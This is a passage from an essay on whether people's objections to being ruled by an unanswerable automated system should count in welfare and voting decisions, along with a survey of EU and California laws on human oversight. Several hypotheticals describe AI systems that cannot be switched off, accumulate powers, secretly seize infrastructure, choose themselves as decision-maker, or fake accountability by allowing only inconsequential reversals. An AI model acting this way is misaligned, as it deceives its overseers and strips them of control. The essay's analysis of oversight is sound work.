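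**Is the objection to a trait or to a relation of power?** This rule would discard the patient's objection, which is to what the surgeon is, and count the residents' objection, which is to power that nobody can check. But some objections to traits are reasonable. A woman who has been raped may want a female doctor to examine her, however kind and skilful the male doctor is. And a white clerk who refuses to take orders from a black manager objects to a relation of power, but his objection is still racist. The rule would also discard any preference for a human doctor over an equally accountable program, and many people would want to discuss that preference before discarding it.

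**Could the actor meet the condition?** Whether the actor could meet a condition doesn't settle whether the condition is fair. The two cases do differ in this respect, since the surgeon can't change her race, whereas engineers could presumably build a water system that the council can overrule. But it is unfair for a patient to accept only a surgeon of her own religion, even though the surgeon could convert, and a defendant can reasonably object to a judge who is his accuser's brother, even though the judge can't change that. If the designers have made the water system impossible for anyone ever to change, the residents have more reason to object.

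One rule would count a preference about who may act only if the person who holds it is subject to the decision. This handles Prude's case well, since Lewd's reading is not done to Prude. But the rule would still count the preference of the patient, who is clearly subject to the surgeon's decisions. It would also exclude the preference of someone who objects that prisoners in the next town live under an unaccountable system, even though the prisoners may be unable to object themselves.

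**Does the excluded party have a claim of its own?** The surgeon loses work and standing, while a water system presumably loses nothing. This explains much of the difference between the two cases, but having something to lose can't be decisive, because a usurping general loses far more than the surgeon if citizens get rid of him. Replying that the general never had a claim to govern doesn't distinguish him from the surgeon, who has no claim to operate on this particular patient and could be turned down for a hospital closer to home. She does have a claim not to be turned down because of her race, but anyone who appeals to that claim has already decided that race is a bad reason, which the rule was supposed to establish.

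C. Edwin Baker, whose proposal Chang discusses, would count external preferences except when they deny the equal worth of persons. If the patient's reason for refusing the surgeon is that she thinks black people inferior, her preference wouldn't count. The residents' objection doesn't deny anyone's equal worth, since they are asking for control over something that controls them.

I think Baker's rule is the best of the proposals, but it misses some cases. Chang cites Larry Alexander's observation that people can think it immoral for women to perform certain roles without believing that women matter less than men. A patient who refuses a female surgeon on that ground satisfies the rule, and so does one who is only uncomfortable around people of another race.

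One way to avoid the problem might be to let everyone refuse whomever they like but forbid public bodies to help them discriminate. In a 1984 case that Chang cites, the US Supreme Court held that a state can't deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she has married a man of another race. Private biases may be beyond the law's reach, the Court said, but the law "cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". A hospital could follow the same principle by letting a patient refuse an operation but not changing its rota to suit her.

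This works for the patient because she can refuse, but the residents can't refuse the town's water and need the town to act on their objection. The town therefore still needs a reason to act on the residents' objection when the hospital may not act on the patient's. Baker's concern with equal worth provides one in the clearest cases.

### The case for counting them

Defenders of the residents can say that who governs them is their own affair, but it is unclear whether Dworkin would agree. The residents' preference looks external because it concerns an opportunity, control of the reservoir, that the town assigns to the system. It also looks personal, since being able to dismiss whoever sets one's ration is an opportunity for oneself. Chang points out that Dworkin never says what counts as a good, and that a broad enough definition would turn every external preference into a personal one.

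Chang's own version is more helpful, because he would count moral convictions when they affect what people want for themselves and ignore them only when people want to impose them on others. A planner who ignored all moral convictions would have to disregard the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling and try to make them recycle less. Chang also quotes an economist's remark that nobody studying the demand for fish before the Second Vatican Council proposed leaving out Catholics on the grounds that they ate it out of duty. A resident who doesn't want to live under a ruler she can't dismiss is more like these Catholics than like Prude.

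The residents share a reservoir, so a resident can't choose who rations her water without also choosing for her neighbours. A surveyor could ask her how much she would mind the unanswerable system if she had her own well and the system rationed only other people's water. If 2 of her 8 units of objection would remain, those 2 are external and the other 6 concern her own life. With 80 objectors like her, the personal part comes to 480 units, so the answerable system still wins. If 4 of the 8 units are external, the personal part is 320 and the unanswerable system wins.

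Harsanyi himself provides an argument for counting some preferences about who decides. He thought that traditional utilitarianism asks too much, because someone who reads a novel for pleasure would always have to ask whether she could be doing more good. People value being free to choose, and might prefer a society that achieves somewhat less if it leaves them more freedom. So he added a *procedural utility* $V$ for free personal choice. If the best strategy has outcome utility $W^*$ and another has $W^{**}$, the other is equally permissible as long as

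$$W^{**} + V \geq W^*$$

If the same formula applied to the drought town, the town could choose the answerable system, even though its outcomes total 6,600 and the alternative's total 7,000, if making the choice itself was worth at least 400. Harsanyi was writing about individuals who want to plan their own lives, and he didn't extend his argument to a town that wants to govern itself. But he clearly didn't think that a utilitarian must ignore who makes a decision.

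Excluding some preferences also creates a problem for welfarists. A sadist's pleasure is as real as anyone else's, so a welfarist who refuses to count it needs a reason other than how much welfare it contains. Goodin disputes this, arguing that facts about why people want things are still facts about their utilities. Chang concedes that once the source of a person's utility matters as well as its quantity, the theory is no longer utilitarian, or even welfarist in Sen's sense.

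Chang seems to be right about this, at least when the sadist has no other preference that conflicts with his sadism. Philosophers justify ignoring racist preferences on the grounds that everyone deserves equal concern, or that morality rests on goodwill. Someone who accepts such reasons can't reject the residents' objection by saying that only welfare matters. They might reply that these reasons can justify only ignoring preferences, never giving them weight. They would then have to explain why equality forbids a hospital to exclude a surgeon by race but is irrelevant to whether a town should live under a system it can't dismiss.

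### Preferences that rest on mistakes

Many people who object to a machine overestimate how often it fails. Harsanyi would count only a person's *true preferences*, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind, and not her *manifest preferences*, which her behaviour reveals. If a patient would give up 12 units to avoid a program, but only 4 once she learned its real error rate, he would count 4. The other 8 came from a false belief about outcomes, so they were not part of an actor preference.

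Correcting people's beliefs can also reveal objections they haven't expressed. Someone who is content with the town's water system because he thinks the council can switch it off may object strongly when he learns that the council can't. A planner who corrects only the mistaken beliefs that turn people against machines isn't estimating anyone's true preferences.

It is also hard to know what people would think if they knew everything. In keeping with his principle of preference autonomy, Harsanyi suggests elsewhere that we correct a person's preferences only if she would approve of the correction once she learned of her mistake. This safeguard is useful because the planner can often tell her the facts and ask. If she hears the error rate, believes it and still refuses the program, the planner has no grounds for correcting her preference unless he can point to another mistake.

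Goodin is more willing to let officials overrule people's judgements of their own interests. People tell themselves that accidents happen to others, and they come to terms with what they can't have. Officials with no personal stake escape these pressures, so they may judge better. But he adds that officials must answer to voters, who will remove them if they do too much that isn't in citizens' interests. His argument therefore can't be used to defend the unanswerable system. That system might know the residents' interests better than they do, but they couldn't remove it if it turned out not to.

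### Counting on later acceptance

Even a well-informed objection may fade once a system is running. If the town installs the unanswerable system and the 80 residents never stop objecting, the discounted loss is 2,400 units, as before. If their extra loss of 8 units per person halves with every schedule, the town ends up about 2,840 units better off than with the answerable system. The choice therefore depends on the planner's forecast of how quickly people will get used to the system.

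Hare, and Kaplow and Shavell, similarly respond to the problem of racist preferences by arguing that policies that go against such preferences may eventually change them, and that welfare may then rise. Chang replies that persecuting a minority would be wrong even if the majority's hatred could never change. Likewise, the hospital should refuse to draw up its rota by race whether or not its patients will change their minds, so the prospect that they will can't be what justifies the refusal. If the town is entitled to override the residents' objection, it too needs a reason that would hold even if they never got used to the system.

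The reason an objection fades also matters. Residents may have been won over by good rationing, or they may, perhaps like Clara, have given up on something they can't change. To find out which, the town could run a trial and then ask residents whether they want to continue, while they can still say no. This is possible with the answerable system but not with one that nobody can switch off, because by the time residents have tried it, they have lost the power to reject it. A planner can therefore rely on later acceptance much more safely when he doesn't have to assume it in advance.

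The system may also cause the acceptance. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that AI systems can make recommendations, persuade people and alter their choices while also responding to those choices. A system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, so people's choices aren't always independent evidence of their welfare. Ruan would instead measure value by people's lasting capabilities, including agency, and wouldn't let gains elsewhere make up for losses below critical thresholds. On that view, even a contented town might have lost a capability, such as agency, that more water couldn't replace.

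Ruan's argument could also cast doubt on the objections, since newspapers, films and rival companies may have taught people to fear machines. A planner who ignored every preference that somebody had influenced would have none left to count. But we have particular reason to distrust approval that an actor has won through its own persuasion, much as we wouldn't let a judge rule on a complaint against himself. If the unanswerable system sends residents daily messages about how well it is doing, their growing support is weak evidence that it should stay in charge.

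Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, distrust people's preferences even when no machine has shaped them. They argue that coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, and that developers shouldn't align AI to an aggregate of them. Language models trained on people's approval learn to agree with users who are wrong, although people say they want honest answers. Kazeev and Phan would train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let people's differing values decide only among options within those limits.

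Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject adding up preferences, but they want everyone affected to negotiate the norms that each AI system should follow. Kazeev and Phan worry that if the people negotiating have bad values, the procedure will endorse those values. For the drought town, this means that a majority's wish to be ruled by the council, or by a machine, isn't enough to show that the arrangement is good, nor is the objection of 80 residents enough to show that an arrangement is bad.

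But their scepticism does little to justify the unanswerable system. They treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh, and a system would violate it by deceiving residents for their own good or by secretly taking over the waterworks. They also say that AI shouldn't help anyone turn intelligence into arbitrary power, and they value the rule of law partly because it makes public accountability possible. So even if the residents' preferences shouldn't decide the matter, the residents could still object to a system that seizes the waterworks and answers to no one.

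## Weights, permissions and the prior choice of who decides

A planner who accepts that the residents' objection should count still has to decide how. He could subtract their actor costs from each option's welfare total. He could also bar some actors and maximise welfare over the remaining options, or let the residents choose who decides before anyone compares water schedules.

### Adding actor costs to the total

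Subtracting the losses put the answerable system first when 80 residents objected, with losses of 2 under that system and 10 under the unanswerable one. In a different case, only ten residents object, but far more strongly, with losses of 2 and 25.

| Who rations the water | Each of the ten objectors | Each of the other 90 | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable system | 64 | 66 | 6,580 |
| Unanswerable system | 45 | 70 | 6,750 |

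The unanswerable system comes out 170 units ahead, because 90 people gain 4 units each and ten lose 19 each. If the gain and loss per person stayed the same, eight of the 90 would have to join the objectors to reverse the result.

A planner could protect them by giving more weight to the worst-off. If only the worst-off resident counts, the answerable system scores higher, by 64 to 45. But the geometric mean, which favours the worst-off less strongly, still puts the unanswerable system ahead, by about 67.0 to 65.8. Counting only the worst-off would also let one resident block a system by reporting a large enough loss, however much the other 99 stood to gain.

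Even under a simple sum, residents have a reason to exaggerate. If each of the ten objectors reports a welfare loss of 43 under the unanswerable system instead of 25, the answerable system wins by 6,580 to 6,570. The other 90 can respond by claiming to strongly prefer having a machine in charge.

Economists have a standard remedy, the pivotal mechanism, which charges anyone whose report changes the decision for the net loss this causes everyone else. Suppose one objector exaggerates enough to change the result on her own, while everyone else tells the truth. She gains 19 units but has to pay for the others' combined loss of 189, so she would have done better to be honest. The remedy fails if two objectors exaggerate together. If each reports a loss of 500, either report alone would have changed the result, so neither objector pays anything. The mechanism also needs a way to convert units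 of utility into money, and the same payment may be a week's food for one resident and a trivial sum for another.

Even if residents reported honestly, the planner would still need a common unit to compare their gains and losses. If one unit on an objector's scale is worth more than about 1.9 units on her neighbours' scales, the ten losses outweigh the 90 gains and the town should choose the answerable system. Residents' choices can't show how the scales compare, so the planner has to compare how much a larger ration matters to one person with how much being able to overrule the system matters to another.

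As machines improve, the weights may also become too small to change which system wins. Suppose 80 residents object, with the original costs of 2 and 10, and the unanswerable system's outcome utility rises from 70 to 80 while the answerable system's stays at 66. The unanswerable system now wins by 7,200 to 6,440. It takes the lead once its outcome utility passes 72.4.

Whether this overrides anyone depends on whether the costs are fixed. At an outcome utility of 80, each objector values the unanswerable system at 70 and the answerable one at 64, so all 100 residents prefer the unanswerable system. The total goes against the objectors' wishes only when the outcome utility is between 72.4 and 74. The danger is that the planner measures a cost of 10 while the system only rations water, then keeps using that figure after the system takes over the hospital and the police. If the objectors' true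 cost has risen to 25, the unanswerable system's full total is only 6,000 and the planner should choose the answerable system. A planner who relies on weights therefore has to measure them again before the system gains each new power, while the town can still refuse.

### Barring an actor before comparing welfare

A *permission rule* fixes which actors may decide before anyone compares the options by welfare. The town might permit only actors that residents or their representatives can question, correct and remove. The council qualifies because residents can vote it out, and the answerable system qualifies if the council can also dismiss it. The planner then picks the permitted actor with the highest full total. In all the cases above this is the answerable system, however much the unanswerable one improves. A resident with a lexical preference ranks the options similarly for herself, but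 a permission rule also binds neighbours who don't mind who decides.

Such a rule depends on something other than people's utilities, so by Kaplow and Shavell's 2001 theorem, it must sometimes choose an option that everyone likes less. This happens in the town if all 100 residents object only slightly, with objections that lower each resident's utility by 3 under the unanswerable system and by 2 under the answerable one, leaving 67 and 64. The rule still chooses the answerable system, so everyone loses 3 units. If the unanswerable system could provide more water, the loss would grow, because the rule would still bar that system.

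In their 2004 reply to critics, Kaplow and Shavell apply the theorem to the views that rewards should follow merit and that society should judge policies by people's capabilities instead of their utilities. A town therefore can't avoid the problem by saying that its rule protects a capability, such as control over one's environment.

Defenders of a permission rule could follow Sen and reject the Pareto principle as a universal rule. They could also let the people the rule protects waive it. A patient who has a right to a human doctor can waive it for her own treatment without affecting anyone else. But the residents share a reservoir, so somebody would have to waive the rule for all of them.

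If a waiver needs every resident's consent, the town can install the unanswerable system whenever everyone prefers it, so the rule no longer forces on them an option they all like less. But one resident could hold out, perhaps hoping for a favour in return. If a majority can grant the waiver, the ten strong objectors lose their protection, because the other 90 would vote to set the rule aside. The council could act faster than the residents, but it holds its power to overrule the system on their behalf, and councillors might gladly give up that power if people would then blame the system for unpopular schedules. Clearly, neither the system nor the firm that sells it should be able to grant the waiver.

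People who move to the town later can't consent in advance, so a fair waiver would have to expire. A waiver can expire even for a system whose reasoning nobody understands, as long as somebody can switch the system off when the waiver runs out. Residents could never take back a waiver for the unanswerable system, because nobody can switch it off.

Waivers that need everyone's consent can make the town's ranking circular, just as exceptions for unanimous preferences did when the planner ranked systems by outcomes alone. The town can avoid this by taking the steps in a fixed order. For example, it could choose the best permitted actor and then ask once whether everyone would exchange it for a barred one.

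The most serious objection to a ban arises when the barred system would save lives. Suppose the town also needs a system to dispatch its ambulances, and the unaccountable one would save 12 more people a year than the accountable one. Under a strict ban, 12 people a year die whom the town could have saved, and some of them may never have minded who sent the ambulance.

How much of this loss could be avoided under the ban depends on why the unanswerable system does better. If it is faster because nobody has to approve each dispatch, the answerable system could also act without prior approval. It would still be accountable, provided that others can review and correct its decisions and stop it. Suppose this change saves ten of the 12 people, and the ban still leads to two deaths a year because the council sometimes reverses correct decisions. A system that nobody can stop might also fail in a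 way that nobody can correct. If such a failure would kill 500 people, an annual probability of 0.4 per cent is enough to cancel the unanswerable system's remaining advantage.

That calculation gives even people who care only about outcomes a reason to support the ban. If the risk of failure were zero, the ban's defenders would have to say that residents may let two neighbours die each year to keep control of their ambulances. Many people would reject this, so the town might prefer a ban with an exception for emergencies. For example, a system could act without supervision if the council couldn't meet, and return control after seven days. Somebody other than the system would have to declare the emergency, and the town would need to be able to switch it off if it didn't return control.

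### Choosing who decides first

So far, a planner has either measured the actor costs or written the permission rule. The residents could instead vote on who rations the water before anyone compares schedules. Suppose they choose between the two automated systems, and each resident votes for the one she values more.

| Residents who object, with their costs for the answerable and unanswerable systems | Highest full total | Permission rule | Majority vote |
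|---|---|---|---|
| 80 residents, 2 and 10 | Answerable | Answerable | Answerable |
| 34 residents, 2 and 14 | Answerable | Answerable | Unanswerable |
| 10 residents, 2 and 25 | Unanswerable | Answerable | Unanswerable |
| 100 residents, 2 and 3 | Unanswerable | Answerable | Unanswerable |
| 80 residents, 2 and 10, with the unanswerable system's outcome worth 80 | Unanswerable | Answerable | Unanswerable |

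The vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so the 34 objectors lose by 66 to 34 even though the full total slightly favours them, at 6,532 to 6,524. But nobody has to compare one resident's units with another's, and no resident gains by exaggerating, because with only two options she can't do better than vote for the one she prefers.

A vote asks which option people prefer, whereas Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, start from what people find acceptable. In their model, a decision consists of the circumstances $x$, a rule $f$ and the outcome $y = f(x)$ that the rule gives in those circumstances. Each person has a condition, which they call an axiom, with $A_i(x,f,y) = 1$ if person $i$ accepts the decision and 0 if she doesn't. One way to decide is to choose the rule that satisfies the most people:

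$$\max_{f} \sum_{i} A_i(x, f, f(x))$$

Conditions can concern outcomes, such as "the hospital must get enough water", or rules, such as "the rule must treat every household alike". They can also combine the two. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher insists on a particular voting rule for a conference's best-paper prize unless her own paper wins, in which case she doesn't mind which rule the conference used.

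The town needs to adapt this model to represent actor preferences. In the model, a rule is a function from circumstances to outcomes, so two actors who would always set the same schedules follow the same rule, and no condition on the rule can distinguish them. The fixed-outcome test compares exactly these actors. But Abramowitz and Mattei allow an outcome to be any kind of object, so a modeller can describe it as a schedule together with the actor who set it and that actor's authority.

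Suppose the ten strong objectors accept any schedule that the council can reverse, and the other 90 accept any ration worth at least 65 to them. The ten accept the council's own schedule, the 90 accept the unanswerable system's, and all 100 accept the answerable system's. Counting acceptances therefore protects the ten and leaves their neighbours only slightly worse off, whereas the ten were overridden under both the welfare total and the majority vote. But the result depends on the conditions people set. If the 90 insist on a ration worth 68, the unanswerable system wins by 90 acceptances to 10. A resident content with 66 therefore has a reason to claim that she needs 68.

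When some people set conditions on outcomes and others set conditions on rules, there can also be a rule that satisfies a majority in each situation but no single rule that does so in all of them. Abramowitz and Mattei prove this with an abstract example, which a town with wet and dry weeks can illustrate. Dora wants normal rations in wet weeks and strict rations in dry weeks, and doesn't mind what rule produces them. Emil accepts only a rule of normal rations every week, and Faye accepts only a rule of strict rations every week. Emil's rule satisfies him and Dora in wet weeks, and Faye's rule satisfies her and Dora in dry weeks, but no single rule satisfies two people in both kinds of week.

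The town might try to satisfy two people every week by using Emil's rule when it is wet and Faye's when it is dry. It would then be following Dora's pattern, which neither Emil nor Faye accepts as a rule. If the town told Emil in a wet week that it was using his rule, he would be misled about what it would have done in a dry one. Abramowitz and Mattei call this *counterfactual deception*. An automated system could mislead residents about the council's power in the same way, by letting the council reverse only schedules that make no difference to the system's goals. Residents would see occasional reversals and wrongly conclude that the council could reverse any schedule. To find out which schedules the council could reverse, they would have to inspect how the system treats reversals as well as the schedules it sets.

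### Who decides who decides

Before the residents can vote on who rations their water, they need a voting rule, and somebody has to choose that too. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in their 1962 work on constitutions. According to Barberà and Jackson (2000), they then avoided it and concentrated on unanimous consent. Barberà and Jackson's paper, *Choosing How to Choose*, asks which voting rules would survive a vote held under those same rules.

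A voting rule in their model is a number $s$, and a change passes if at least $s$ of the $n$ voters support it. The rule is *self-stable* if, for every alternative rule $s'$,

$$\#\{\,i : U_i(s') > U_i(s)\,\} < s$$

where $U_i(s)$ is how much voter $i$ values having rule $s$. In words, too few people prefer any other rule to be able to adopt it. California once had a rule that lacked this kind of stability. School bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000, 53.4 per cent of them voted to lower it to 55 per cent.

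People care about the voting rule because it affects how often they get their way. In the model, each voter knows how likely she is to favour change, but not which side she will take on the next question. She gets 1 if her side wins and 0 if it loses. If all voters are equally likely to favour change and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. This holds even if they are all very conservative, because each is more likely to be on the larger side, whatever the split.

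When voters differ, there may be no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters, three of whom have an even chance of favouring change, while the other two are more cautious. If a change requires three votes, the first three voters will lower the requirement to two. The two cautious voters can then raise it back to three. If the requirement is four, four voters want to lower it to three, and if it is one or five, all five want to change it.

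Many constitutions have a separate rule for amendments. Barberà and Jackson show that combining a simple majority for ordinary decisions with unanimity for amendments is self-stable in every society, because there is always someone who doesn't want to raise the ordinary requirement and someone who doesn't want to lower it. The more familiar two-thirds requirement for amendments can fail to make majority rule self-stable. Suppose that in a society of 16, 11 people almost always favour change and the other five almost never do. The 11 want ordinary changes to need fewer votes than a majority, and since they are just over two thirds of the voters, they can amend the rule.

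Under this model, the town could protect a minority without giving it control over everything. It could let 51 residents appoint or dismiss a system that answers to the council, but require 91 to install one that nobody could dismiss. The ten strong objectors could block the second kind of system. In effect, the town would have a permission rule that 91 residents can waive. But if 51 residents can lower the requirement from 91, the protection is no stronger than a simple-majority requirement, as was the case with California's requirement for school bonds.

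A voting rule can last because people don't want to change it or because they can't. Self-stability depends on whether enough voters want a change to pass it. No number of votes could remove the unanswerable system, even if all 100 residents wanted it gone. Barberà and Jackson also say they are studying which constitutions last, not which are better. Requiring unanimity for changes protects whatever rule the town already has, and someone had to choose that rule first.

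Semih Koray (2000) set a stricter test, which Barberà and Jackson describe. He asked which methods of social choice would select themselves from a list of possible methods, and found that if people's preferences can vary widely enough, only dictatorial methods do. Barberà and Jackson avoid this result partly because they require only that no other rule can gather enough votes to replace the existing one. Koray's result is a reason not to be impressed if an automated system, asked to find the best decision-maker for the town, chooses itself, since a dictator would do the same.

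### What the law bars, requires and lets people contest

Lawmakers have mostly chosen permission rules, many with exceptions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The Court also held that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

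The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person concerned or if she explicitly consents, and a law may authorise automation if it provides suitable safeguards. Consent here works like a patient's waiver, but a legislature can waive the rule for people who never agreed. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The Article protects people from automated decisions about them as individuals, so it probably wouldn't apply to a schedule that gives every household in the drought town the same ration.

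Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system. The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water. If the drought town's systems belonged to this category, only the answerable one could comply. These duties did not yet apply in October 2026.

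Article 14 gives people no right to appeal decisions that affect them. The overseers work for whoever uses the system, so a resident would have to persuade them to intervene. Elsewhere, the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but not for critical infrastructure such as water supply.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers who rely primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision, for example by checking personnel files or interviewing witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the system's output or finds it misleading,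 the employer may not use that output.

An employee dismissed in this way must receive a written notice that names a human contact, and can request a description of the data about her that the system used. The law gives her no right to make the employer reconsider. She can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who may investigate and issue a penalty, and public prosecutors can also enforce the law. If it is clear in a case before a court or the Commissioner that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the system. An earlier draft would also have let workers sue for damages themselves.

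Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it would burden businesses "using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Narrowing the law fits the finding that people object to machines in some decisions much more than in others, though Newsom's stated concern was the burden on employers. Another 2026 California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS.

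SB 947 also lets a union waive the law for workers covered by a collective agreement, but only if the agreement makes the waiver explicit, sets out their pay and conditions, and protects them from algorithmic management. This addresses the problem of a single holdout, although a worker who disagrees with her union can't keep the law's protection for herself.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that would save more than this by skipping the human review might treat the penalty as a fee. The ban would then work like an actor cost, which a large enough gain can outweigh. But the law also allows prosecutors to seek court orders and punitive damages, which make it harder for an employer to break the rule just by paying a fee.

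Governments have discussed a comparable rule for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without agreeing on a treaty. The current negotiating group has to formulate elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. Many governments want to prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully or under sufficient human control, and regulate the rest. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement and leave autonomous weapons without a specific ban, just as one resident could block an amendment that required unanimity.

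| Law or proposal | Bars an actor | Requires a human | Gives a right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions by machines alone, with exceptions | If the person asks, where an exception for contract or consent applies | Yes, in the same cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not by name, though a system that nobody can oversee would fail | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |
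| California's SB 947 | Yes, as the sole basis for discipline or dismissal | Yes, if the employer relies primarily on the system | No, but employees can complain to the Labor Commissioner |
| Two-part proposal for autonomous weapons | Yes, for some weapons | Yes, for the others | No |

All four treat human involvement as the main safeguard, and only Article 22 gives the person affected a way to contest the decision. SB 947 doesn't restrict a manager who dismisses someone on a whim without using software. If he does use software, the reviewer may be a colleague who answers to him and not to the employee. Such a law gives an employee who objects to machines most of what she wants, but if she objects to bosses she can't challenge, she gets a notice, a contact and a description of her data, with no way to make them change their minds.
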